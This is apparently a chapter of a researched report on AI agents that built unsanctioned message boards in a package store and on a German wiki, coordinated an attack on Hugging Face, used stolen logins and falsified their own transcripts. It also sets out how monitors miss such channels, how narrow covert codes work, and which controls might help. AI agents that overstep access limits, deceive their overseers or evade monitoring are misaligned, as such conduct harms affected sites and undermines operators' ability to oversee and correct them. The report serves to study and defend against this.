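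Outsiders worked out what had happened. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, of a group led by the Nightingale Collective, rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their report on 4 September, 103 days after the first successful edit. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, writes that the activity went undetected until late August. Nobody had publicly identified it as the work of AI agents before then, but the moderator had seen the pages in June and taken them for ordinary spam.

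OpenAI probably knew earlier as well. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the edits stopped abruptly after visits from visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses. The researchers took this as a sign that staff had found the activity and shut it down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and has not said when it found out.

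### Why the counts differ

News reports give different totals for the wiki, partly because they count different things, but the differences are too small to affect the overall account. Willison's 13,000 edits cover one week. Reuters' figure of "more than 15,000" edits is a minimum, so it is consistent with the roughly 17,000 posts that SiliconANGLE reports for DseWiki. The researchers' report puts the total at about 18,000 posts. Some of the extra thousand may come from neighbouring wikis, since the agents tried several, but ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* attributes all 18,000 to DseWiki.

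The reported duration varies for a similar reason. The period from 24 May to 2 July is 39 days, which Ars Technica rounds to six weeks. Other reports give two months because the activity fell in May and June.

The number of agents is less certain than the number of posts. Ars Technica reports 3,700 different names, but the agents chose all of them, and an agent could have used several names or the same name as another agent. METR could determine the number of agents for the package store because it had transcripts, but a wiki's public history contains only what the agents posted and the account details that the site kept.

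### What is confirmed and what is attributed

OpenAI has acknowledged the "wiki incident", so there is no longer serious doubt that it was behind the agents on DseWiki. The outside evidence was good but circumstantial. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone could have chosen those names. The visits from OpenAI addresses, followed by the sudden stop, were stronger evidence.

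People outside OpenAI attributed most of the other sites to its agents. Within days of the report, volunteers found more places where agents seemed to have gathered. Fortune (2026) counted 12 further websites and described the agents as "seemingly" OpenAI's. Similar wording or timing can suggest that two sites are connected, but this evidence is weaker once a case is famous, because people can imitate the posts.

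On 5 October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported on activity by agents that it attributes to OpenAI. It found that the agents edited wikis, attacked a public note-taking tool and burdened servers with millions of requests, according to the summary in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026). Wikimedia discovered the activity itself, without a report from OpenAI. Edits and heavy traffic show that agents were acting outside their limits, but do not by themselves show that they were communicating. Only sites where agents answered or addressed one another, as they did on DseWiki, are clear cases of an improvised channel.

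### What the incidents show about agents from different companies

Nearly all the agents in the package store were copies of one model. METR attributes about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. The internal model was similar in size, but OpenAI had trained it for persistence and collaboration between agents. During the attack, OpenAI was running both models without the safeguards in its customers' versions.

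These agents had unusually good conditions for cooperation. They shared much of their training, which probably helped them understand each other's terse messages. Their tasks were similar or identical, and they expected the same grader to judge them. They also had no rival principals, so an agent that shared a discovery did not harm the company it worked for. The planning agent and the logistics agent in the shipment to Zurich have none of these advantages.

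However, agents did not need identical training to use what others had left. GPT-5.6 Sol agents posted on the board, and one used a login from it to read protected data. On 19 July, agents running a third OpenAI model, also internal, found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. They did not have to negotiate with the earlier agents or share a code with them. Another company's model could presumably do the same with clear instructions in English.

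The wiki is the closer parallel for agents of different companies, because it was open to everyone. Another developer's agent could have found it while searching the web for the same test questions, read the answers and added its own. There is no evidence from DseWiki that this happened. METR mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, so the tendency is not unique to OpenAI's models. But boards improvised among one company's agents are not evidence that agents from different companies have used one together.

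## Why unknown channels weaken monitoring

OpenAI kept its agents' transcripts and could read them, but agents still used the company's package store as a message board from 12 May until 20 July, with a break of about three days while staff replaced the store. Five weaknesses in monitoring could help explain why this went on for so long, though the evidence from 2026 supports some of them much better than others.

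### Plans spread across several transcripts

A monitor usually reads one agent's transcript at a time. Suppose a thief wants to know where a shipment of expensive pumps will stand unguarded. She asks one agent for the train's timetable, another which yards the train stops in overnight, and a third which yards have guards. Each transcript contains a harmless question about freight, but she needs all three answers to work out where and when the pumps will be unguarded.

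*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes the problem formally. Let *h* be the harm and τ₁, …, τₚ the traces of *p* agents. The dangerous case is when no single τⱼ entails *h*, but their union does. A monitor that reads each trace alone has the same limitation as one that checks a conversation one message at a time. A company that controls all the agents can merge their traces in chronological order and read the result as a single trace, in which each message between agents appears twice, as sent and as received.

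Merging real transcripts is laborious. The transcripts METR studied were often many millions of tokens long, and they included approximate times for the start and end of a run but none for individual actions. The investigators estimated the missing times from moments when an agent saw the time, for instance by running the `date` command. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, enough to place a reply well before its question.

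The attack on Hugging Face is fairly limited evidence for this first weakness, because a monitor could have raised an alarm from any one of many transcripts. One agent wrote "We've found other agents!" when it discovered the board, and others noted that nobody had authorised the attack. The scale and organisation were harder to see. With about 285 transcripts, METR was still very unsure how sophisticated the coordination was. It could reconstruct the large joint projects only after it had nearly all the transcripts and could match the writers of messages with their readers.

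The problem is more serious if the thief's three agents belong to three different companies, because none of the companies can merge the traces. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this a "population-scale monitoring gap", in which an organisation can fully observe its own agents but not the wider pattern they take part in.

### No complete list of channels

An operator could log every channel if it knew them all, but any place where one agent can write and another can read may become a channel, even if its builders never intended it. After staff replaced OpenAI's package store, agents put their messages in folder names instead of files. METR also found messages in the property fields of stored entries and in requests for nonexistent web pages, whose invented titles the store saved. Outside the store, agents exchanged files through Hugging Face datasets and another company's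 service.

METR searched all its transcripts for communication outside the main board. That search missed the property fields, which the investigators found by accident during a separate search for deleted messages. They had missed this channel even though they could read the agents' reasoning and knew that the agents were communicating.

The public web is harder to search. Reuters relied on six separate groups of investigators for its report on the additional websites OpenAI's agents had used, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026). OpenAI had not published a list that anyone could check these findings against.

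An incomplete list of channels may still cover most of the traffic. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the package store in the period METR studied, and METR's impression was consistent with that. However, this percentage can include only communication that somebody has found, and it leaves out everything that passed outside the store.

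*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that strictly limiting how much information leaks need not limit the worst damage, because agents that share some means of coordination can reserve even a very narrow channel for the few facts that matter most. For example, an agent might want to tell others whether a particular ExploitGym task is impossible. With 898 tasks and two possible answers, it needs 1,796 different messages. Two letters are enough if capitals count separately, because they allow 52 × 52 = 2,704 combinations.

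The agents would first have to agree on what the letters mean, which is an obstacle for agents that have never interacted. Copies of one model might arrive at the same code more easily. The messages on OpenAI's board were far longer than two letters, so the incident doesn't show that agents already communicate this briefly.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicts in *Import AI 472* (2026) that more capable agents will increasingly find ways to build their own communication systems, which could help them form groups and develop misaligned goals. Most of the detailed evidence for this prediction so far comes from one company's models over a few months.

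### Tests that assume independent runs

A developer that runs a safety test 1,000 times usually treats the results as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. If the agents can influence one another, the results are worth less. For *n* runs in which any two have correlation *r*, and each result has variance σ², the average result has variance

(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

An average of *m* independent runs has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative:

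*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

| Correlation between runs | Effective sample size of 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 5 |

Adding more runs helps very little, because the effective number of independent runs, *m*, can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between runs. With a correlation of 0.05, a million runs count as no more than 20 independent ones. If 1,000 independent runs contain no failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. If 20 independent runs contain no failure, the developer can only be 95% confident that the rate is below about 14%.

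These correlations are assumed. Nobody has published an estimate of *r* for OpenAI's agents, but their behaviour was clearly far from independent. According to METR, the share of agents on the board who took part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. The others knew about this opportunity only because an agent had posted it, although some might then have joined without any encouragement, since the attack had become more promising for all of them.

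The worst feature of such a test is that the agents may behave independently until one of them makes a discovery, and a single value of *r* also hides this. Suppose each run has a 1% chance of failure. With 1,000 independent runs, the developer would expect about ten failures and would almost certainly see at least one. If all the runs fail or succeed together, 99 tests in 100 would show no failures and the other would show 1,000. A developer that ran the test once would probably conclude that the model was safe.

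Shared messages also distort measurements of ability. An agent that copies a flag from the board can get credit for a skill it lacks, and a test of one isolated agent can underestimate what a group will do. METR thinks the group on the board reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One was collecting information about the scoring program after an agent had submitted its answer and could no longer act.

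A developer that knows about a channel can count all the connected runs as one trial, or separate them and run them again. A developer that doesn't know will treat the runs as independent and report a margin of error that is far too narrow. This weakness depends more directly than the other four on the channel being unknown.

### A few real cases among thousands of alarms

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 transcripts come from agents that used an unsanctioned channel. The monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

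| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Used the channel | 950 | 50 |
| Did not use it | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or 8.7%, are real. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, reviewing all of them takes about 1,800 hours, close to a year's work for one person. To make half the alarms real, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to less than 0.1%.

If the incident is large, the problem is smaller than these figures suggest. A reviewer who opens 50 alarms at random has about a 99% chance of finding at least one of the 950 real cases, which can make the others much easier to find. Most of METR's final collection came from a plain text search for the name of the board's folder, followed by the letters "zz" with which agents began their messages. METR traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in that collection.

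But if only two agents had used a channel, the same reviewer would have about a 1% chance of finding either of them, and might have no obvious word to search for. Rarity therefore better explains why a reviewer would miss a quiet exchange between a few agents than why one would miss a board with 1,200 members.

The error rates in the table are invented, but AI monitors do make both kinds of mistake. When METR used a model to search its transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human, at least four of the ten results were false alarms. Another search, for agents that had falsified the output of their commands, found 96 but missed several known cases, including the agent that had founded the main board. These searches covered agents already known to have used the board, so they had a much better chance of finding real cases than a monitor that reads everything.

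### Warnings that staff saw

OpenAI's responders recognised the message board on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so it was not entirely unknown by then. But the alarms did little to show them how important it was. According to OpenAI, the 27 June alarm came from a tool that detected an agent scanning the network for open ports. The second alarm followed the store's collapse in early July, and the third, on 19 July, concerned unusual requests from accounts linked to the store. All three pointed to a security problem, and staff responded with security repairs. After the early July repairs, agents could still create folders, which was all they needed to make a new board.

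The moderator of the German wiki also saw the agents' messages, but took them for spam and had no reason to suspect that agents were communicating.

Poor communication between OpenAI's responders and its leaders explains part of the delay, and that could happen even with a well-known channel. An improvised channel makes poor communication more likely because no team is responsible for its messages and there is no rule for when they are serious enough to stop a test. The warnings also look clearer now than they could have in June. Judging how badly staff misread them would require knowing how many similar alarms had turned out to be harmless.

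### What one investigation required

Two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. What they could establish depended heavily on how many transcripts they had:

| Visit in 2026 | Transcripts available | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | The full message archive arrived late on the last day |
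| 5–6 August | About 285 | These covered only about 30% of the relevant agent activity |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Slightly under 10% of activity on the board was still missing |

The first transcripts came from searches for signs of the break-in. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied transcripts from almost every agent that had interacted with the board. The investigators learned only then that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, because an earlier search for deception had missed it. If the inquiry had ended after the planned two days, its report would have omitted this finding, which is one of its most important for anyone who relies on transcripts.

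The analysis used about $400,000 in API credits (payment for running AI models), which OpenAI provided free, or roughly $300 per transcript. Routine monitoring would cost less, because the analysis included many repeated searches and produced far more detail than a monitor needs to raise an alarm.

Three people could not read such long transcripts in six days, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. METR says these agents were often unreliable. One left out a large amount of data from a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One of the studied agents had used stolen logins to propose a malicious change to a private code repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The first analysis did not make the deception clear.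 A second analyst suggested that the first might have exaggerated the concern, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". METR thinks a human with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but the investigation would have taken far longer.

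#### Falsified transcripts

Agents had also developed a way to falsify transcripts, making them show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the transcript shows the command `echo REAL; sleep`, which should print "REAL" and then pause, but the output was "SPOOFTEST" and appeared at once. Agents shared the method on the board, and at least 96 of the 1,300 transcripts contain such changes. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, and the steps needed to set up the method remained visible, but more careful falsification might have escaped notice.

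OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. METR says that false outputs appear in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. These statements conflict unless OpenAI means that no agent altered a log after the event, or unless its monitors use logs other than those transcripts.

#### Questions left open

The investigators could not run the internal research model because OpenAI had shut it down. Their agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. They could not rule out that agents had changed the message archive on 19 July, when agents had administrator access and OpenAI had not yet copied the archive.

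OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where it notes otherwise. It adds that it chose some of its wording partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions.

### How much was readable

Once the investigators had the right transcripts, they could learn a great deal from them, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their chains of thought. The agents put great effort into falsifying their recorded actions, but METR's search found none planning to manipulate its own reasoning to deceive the scorer. Agents often reasoned about avoiding automated security checks, but they reasoned only rarely and weakly about hiding from people.

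This is substantial evidence that humans could still understand the agents. In one respect, OpenAI was better placed than the manufacturer in an ordinary A2A exchange, because the manufacturer cannot read any of the logistics agent's reasoning.

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That seems plausible, given how explicit the agents were. But the company judged this after studying the incident and improving its ability to recognise this kind of behaviour. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it.

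The agents' openness may not last. METR is unsure why they ignored the possibility that a scorer would read their reasoning. It suggests they may never have learned to guard it because OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their chains of thought. If so, a developer that started punishing suspicious reasoning during training could lose the kind of evidence that made this investigation possible.

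### Whether to close visible channels

OpenAI holds that communication between agents is not a problem in itself, and the incident doesn't refute this, since much of what agents write to one another is harmless. But if the company is right that the improvised channels grew out of training with its official collaboration tool, then training agents to communicate through an approved channel can also lead them to improvise others. In July, the company disabled 311 repositories in the package store that agents had used for messages.

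Some commentators worry that closing channels like these will teach agents to hide their messages. They argue that a hidden channel takes more effort to use than a visible one, so an agent has no reason to use it while the visible channel is open. If the operator closes the visible channel, hidden communication becomes worthwhile whenever the benefit of exchanging information outweighs the effort of using the hidden channel. On this view, an operator might do better to leave one channel open and watch it.

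The agents replaced channels they lost in both the package store and the wiki. In the package store, they switched to writing in folder names because they could still create folders. On the wiki, according to Willison, they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and gave their backup copies names that began with "ZZZ" so that the moderator would reach them last. Both changes helped messages survive, but the agents kept writing in plain language, and the messages were no harder for a person to understand.

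Closing a channel during a test also doesn't change the model. Hidden communication spreads through training only if agents sometimes stumble on it and earn more reward as a result. A person who shuts down a message board every few weeks puts little pressure on agents to hide their messages. An automated monitor that lowers an agent's reward each time it detects a message could add much more, because agents would then learn from every message it missed. The concern about training agents to hide messages therefore applies more to how developers use monitors in training than to whether they lock a package store. Participants in the debate also mention earlier experiments in which models could hide messages only if they had an unmonitored place to work them out, though newer models may need less help.

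Others reply that developers must close known channels anyway, and more direct evidence supports this view. One agent's discovery grew into an attack by hundreds of agents through the board. Leaving a channel open during training can also teach agents to use it, as may have happened with OpenAI's internal research model. Another weakness of the proposal to keep a visible channel and watch it is that OpenAI already had one and did not watch it closely enough.

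Closing channels is unlikely to be enough. Cotra told Axios that relying only on more secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for gaps if they have the same motives. She would instead reduce *b* in the comparison above. An agent that can complete its task honestly gains less from other agents' help, so removing impossible tasks should weaken the incentive to communicate, whether secretly or openly.

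Researchers could test this disagreement directly by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a visible channel and one without, and then searching both for hidden messages. Until someone does, the case for closing known channels is supported by harm that has already happened, whereas leaving them open is justified only by a reaction that nobody observed in these incidents.

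## Measures that keep exchanges between agents visible

An operator that closes every unwanted channel it knows about must still monitor the channels it permits and look for any it missed. Several measures could help, some of which OpenAI adopted after the attack on Hugging Face. There is less evidence for these measures than for the problems they address. Of the 44 evaluation works that Yang and colleagues audited, 42 tested an attack or failure, and only 16 of those also tested a defence.

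### Identifiers and registries

An agent identifier links a running agent to a person or company responsible for it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, much as an investigator can look up a particular Boeing 747. Others could use the identifier to learn whether the system has a safety certificate or whom to contact to shut it down. Chan and colleagues' later *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) treats identifiers as one part of a shared infrastructure outside the agents, which would also shape how agents interact and help people detect and remedy harm.

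A registry would hold the details behind each identifier. The entry for the customs agent might look like this:

```json
{
  "agentId": "customs.example/agents/declare/run-5512",
  "responsibleParty": "Example Customs Ltd",
  "actsFor": "Example Logistics",
  "emergencyContact": "duty-desk@customs.example",
  "status": "active"
}
```

The software that runs the agent would attach the identifier to every outgoing request and sign it. If each company also had to report the identifiers of the agents it used, the manufacturer would learn that a third company had filed its declaration and whom to call about it. But the identifier would not show that a message lacked a unit.

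A signed identifier on the first edit could have helped the moderator of the German wiki, because it would have identified OpenAI. But the agents chose their own names on the wiki, so this measure works only if the operator's software adds the identifier without leaving the choice to the agent.

Somebody has to check who registers and keep the entries current. The operator of a registry that handles every lookup also learns which companies deal with one another, and some of those companies will want to keep that private.

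An identifier also doesn't show what an agent may do. Yang and colleagues describe proposals that bind an agent's authorisation to the user's intent and the current task, so the clerk's 500-euro limit could still apply when the task reaches the customs vendor. These proposals depend on every handoff preserving that information. Revoking an agent's access may come too late if the agent has already passed on its credentials.

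### Gateways for permitted messages

A gateway is a server that all permitted messages must pass through. It checks the sender, the recipient and the form of each message, stores a copy and forwards it.

If the logistics company ran a gateway that required a unit for every weight, the gateway would stop "total weight 1,984" before it reached the customs agent. Somebody would have to think of that rule first, since A2A leaves such details to the companies. Without the rule, the gateway would still keep the message that took the investigator so much persuasion to obtain, but she would still have to ask the logistics company for it.

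Amazon Web Services' *Secure multi-agent orchestration* recommends dividing agents into zones by role and risk, and letting messages cross between zones only along documented paths. It also recommends signing each message, because an encrypted connection protects a message only while it travels. Without a signature, the recipient can't tell whether someone changed the message while it waited in a queue.

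According to the same AWS guidance, teams often monitor the health of each agent but ignore sudden increases in messages or unexpected paths between agents. At OpenAI in July, a baseline for communication might have drawn the responders' attention to the messages themselves. AWS sells the products it recommends, and the guidance includes no tests of them.

A gateway failure can also stop everyone's work, because agents can't send even permitted messages while it is down. A gateway that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 8.8 hours a year (0.001 × 8,760 hours). Two such gateways that fail independently would both be down for about half a minute a year. But two copies of the same software may fail together, and an intruder would have two places to look for the companies' messages.

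A gateway can check only the messages that pass through it. Yang and colleagues make this point about Maris, a system that checks messages and tool calls against a policy. Its protection depends on the relevant traffic passing through its checks, and the notes in OpenAI's package store would have bypassed them.

### Required records and trade secrets

A2A only recommends that companies forward trace labels. A contract could require each company to forward them, to keep the content of its messages for, say, two years, and to release the relevant messages after a failure. The manufacturer's investigator could then use the shipment's trace number to demand the message about the weight.

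If the logistics company won't share its log, it could keep the log itself and give the manufacturer a fingerprint of each entry. A *hash function* turns any text into a short string in such a way that nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same string. When the logistics agent sends its message, the company computes

*h* = *H*(entry, random number)

and sends only *h* to the manufacturer. The random number stops the manufacturer from recovering a short entry by guessing. After the crates get stuck, the company releases that one entry and its random number, and the manufacturer computes *h* again. If somebody had meanwhile changed "1,984" to "1,984 lb", the two fingerprints would differ.

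This takes very few resources and keeps every other entry private. But it proves only that the entry hasn't changed since the company made the fingerprint. The company could have logged something false or left a message out. And the manufacturer won't ask for an entry it doesn't know exists.

### Messages in plain language

An operator can require its agents to write to one another in ordinary language or in a format with a published description. To enforce this rule, the operator could have a second model restate each message and send a person any it cannot explain. Training can support the rule by penalizing drift away from human language.

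The rule would expose a private shorthand among the logistics company's agents, but it wouldn't have prevented the problem with the declaration, because "total weight 1,984" is ordinary English. It also wouldn't ensure that a person could follow messages as terse as those on OpenAI's board.

The main drawback of keeping exchanges visible is lower speed, which mostly affects companies that run many copies of one model and could otherwise have them exchange caches.

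### Separate logins and storage

Isolation gives each run its own login and its own place to write, and makes anything that several runs need, such as a store of software packages, read-only. If the manufacturer had set up its agents this way, two of them could not have left each other notes in the file names of a shared storage service. Because each run has its own login, the log would also show which agent had tried to open another agent's folder.

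OpenAI's repairs in July show why separate logins are not enough. On 5 and 6 July, according to its technical report, OpenAI removed the shared login from new research jobs and restricted which requests agents could send to the package store. The board reappeared on 8 July because agents could still create folders that others could read. After discovering the breach, OpenAI moved all jobs in that environment into virtual machines, initially blocked all outgoing connections, and finally removed the package store from the environment.

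OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline environment in which the company now trains its frontier models. OpenAI had its strongest models attack this environment, and they found ways to communicate between tasks that it had isolated from one another. 虎嗅网's *Agent是关不住的* (2026), a Chinese account of the tests, reports that these channels were slow, that OpenAI gave the attacking models source code and configuration details, and that the tests used hundreds of billions of tokens.

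I read this as a success for the testing and a warning about isolation. The models had help that an ordinary agent would lack, and OpenAI could strengthen its defences and monitoring afterwards. But the boundary that failed had been designed with the Hugging Face attack in mind, and even a slow channel can be enough for agents that need to pass on only one or two facts.

Isolation also has drawbacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the new security standards required substantial engineering and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research." An agent that trains offline can't practise on the live web, and agents with a legitimate reason to share files need an official way to do so.

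### Regular searches for shared stores

Since isolation can fail, an operator can also search for places where one agent writes and another reads. The operator first lists the services that agents can reach. A program then searches those services for entries that don't belong, such as a file in a package store that isn't a package, and for entries that one agent wrote and another opened. At the manufacturer, the program might find delivery times in the names of files that were supposed to contain invoices.

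The timeline in OpenAI's technical report dates the first file that an agent is known to have written to the store to 20 April, well before the board existed and 22 days before the first note. A weekly search would have given about three chances to find the file in those 22 days, though a single stray file might not have caused concern. The timeline also records a two-way exchange on 17 June in a second copy of the store, which a search of the first copy alone would have missed.

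A list of a company's own services also leaves out the public web. The agents that used the German wiki had internet access that should have let them read but not write, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026). An operator can find this kind of mistake by trying to write to the web from inside the agents' environment instead of trusting its settings. OpenAI plans automated checks that regularly test whether its controls work.

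Such searches require little beyond storage and the work of keeping the list up to date. They work best for finding messages that look out of place, and they can't cover a service that isn't on the list.

### Reading many runs together

A monitor that reads only one chain of thought may miss an error that shows up across many runs. For example, the customs agent might write "no unit given, assume kilograms", which is a reasonable guess in a single run. But if a reviewer at the customs vendor finds the same sentence in two hundred runs, all with messages from the same logistics company, she has found a systematic error and can warn the vendor's other customers.

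Comparing transcripts can also reveal contact between agents that should be separate. If an unusual string of letters appears by chance in one transcript in 10,000, the expected number containing it among 1,000 independent transcripts is 0.1, and the probability that five or more contain it is less than one in ten million. Finding five copies is therefore good evidence of a common source, even though the string would mean little in a single transcript. The source may be harmless, because agents with the same task read the same files, so a reviewer would have to exclude anything the task supplied before inferring contact.

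Reading everything carefully would cost too much, so developers use stages. Let *c*₀ be the cost of a cheap detector that runs on all activity, as a share of the agents' own computing cost. A reviewer with relative cost *c*₁ then reads a fraction *f*₁ of the activity, and an investigator with relative cost *c*₂ reads a fraction *f*₂. The total is

*C* = *c*₀ + *f*₁*c*₁ + *f*₂*c*₂.

As an invented example, if the detector costs 2% as much as the agent, a reviewer that costs as much as the agent checks 10% of the activity, and an investigator that costs five times as much as the agent checks 1%, monitoring adds 2% + 10% + 5% = 17% to the agent's cost. This saves money but misses some cases. If the detector passes 90% of bad behaviour to the reviewer and the reviewer recognises 90% of that, they catch 81%.

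OpenAI's system follows this pattern. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, and in suspicious cases automated investigators that use more computing examine the reasoning, the tool actions and the whole sequence of events. In August, OpenAI estimated that the system uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not disclose what share of its total computing is monitored.

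Since the summer, OpenAI has expanded its monitoring, which had concentrated on the internal use of coding agents. By 18 November it covered all internal uses in which a model has tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). A monitor that follows every run from beginning to end can still miss a plan that several runs share. OpenAI's plan of action lists unauthorised coordination between agents or runs among the behaviours that should trigger escalation, which at least gives responders a reason to treat a message board as serious in itself.

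Outside evidence on how well this works is limited. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of testing that found several new weaknesses in the system as it stood on 21 July, before these changes. Rein and Kaufman mainly examined how much agent activity the system covered and whether agents could disable it, so they did not test how well monitors recognise a group.

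#### Training pressure on chains of thought

All of this depends on agents continuing to write down what they are doing. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) examines two indirect measures of whether they will: how well a model can reason without writing anything, and how much it can control the content of its chain of thought. Better base models and some changes in architecture improved reasoning without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the chain of thought. Both measures are imperfect, but together they suggest that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading what they write.

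OpenAI's remedies could add to the problem, because the company is using more reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour during training. Reward models that score only an agent's actions put indirect pressure on its reasoning. If they also score the reasoning, the agent can earn a better score by making its reasoning look more acceptable without changing what it does. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) acknowledges this danger and states the aim of monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to obscure their reasoning.

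The conflict is awkward because a developer that finds a bad plan in a chain of thought will want to train it away. One compromise is to use the alarm to stop the run and repair the task, but to keep it out of the reward. The model would then lose less openness, but the developer would have to correct the underlying behaviour in some slower way.

### Tests made after the attack

OpenAI also built a test to find out whether the safeguards in its commercial products would have changed the outcome. The test measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions from its production systems.

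That is a large effect, but the test has several weaknesses. OpenAI designed it after the attack, knowing which behaviour it wanted to prevent. The comparison changed the software and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show which mattered. The technical report names ChatGPT's production set-up in one passage and that of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in another. The phrase "can fall" may describe a favourable case.

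Even a hundredfold reduction might not protect a large group. Suppose 10% of agents would attempt such an attack without the safeguards and 0.1% with them. If 1,200 agents act independently, the probability that at least one tries is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

Most isolated attempts would fail. But on a message board, one agent that succeeds can tell the rest, so testing agents one at a time may overstate how much safer the group has become. The 10% figure is invented, and the safeguards might also make the other agents less willing to follow its example.

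OpenAI ran a second test with its automatic reviewer, a model that examines tool calls requiring special permissions before they take effect. It can block a call or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI reports that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the attack. Those runs were already known to be dangerous, so the test doesn't measure how many harmless actions the reviewer would have stopped. The reviewer also might never have examined the creation of a folder in the package store, which was enough to start the board.

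Some of these safeguards also conflict with the purpose of the original test. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its usual protections to measure the models' full capabilities. In such tests, it has to rely more on isolation, monitoring and a way to stop the agents.

### Halting a group of agents

To stop a group of agents, an operator needs a list of everything running and a command that reaches all of it. OpenAI lacked a quick way to do this in July. According to its technical report, staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all jobs using the internal model's family, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version that had been handling a little traffic.

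In a second case, in September, a model in a research environment contacted an outside chatbot. 虎嗅网 reports that about two and a half hours passed between confirmation of the alert and a manual stop. OpenAI then suspended the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

The company has since built a central system for this purpose. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system tracks every research job in which a model produces output, and halts that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Unlike a gateway that lets messages through when it breaks, this system stops the models if it fails, so a fault can interrupt a great deal of legitimate research.

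The 35-second halt is also the shortest part of the wait. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a problem. If responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. The main board in July carried more than 70,000 messages and files in about 121 hours, or roughly 580 an hour. At that average rate, agents would post about six messages or files during the halt, nearly 600 in the full hour before the models stopped, and about 1,450 during a delay of two and a half hours.

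An automatic stop avoids most of that wait. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that OpenAI's monitoring now automatically ends a training job if it detects that the model has reached the internet. Automatic stops suit rules with clear violations, but such a rule would be harder to write for messages between agents, most of which are harmless.

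Operators can also slow a group of agents down before anyone decides to stop it. AWS recommends *circuit breakers*, which cut off calls to an agent or service when something goes wrong, so that one failure doesn't spread. The Cooperative AI Foundation wants researchers to study these together with limits on how fast agents may act. In the shipment example, the logistics company might suspend all filings by its agent after two rejected declarations in an hour. This wouldn't release the manufacturer's crates, but it might keep the next customer's crates from getting stuck too.

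Each of these controls works only within one company, so if the manufacturer halts its planning agent, the logistics and customs agents will continue the tasks they have accepted. Stopping them would not undo what they had already done, and someone at the logistics company would still have to withdraw the declaration.

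## Standards, law and responsibility across companies

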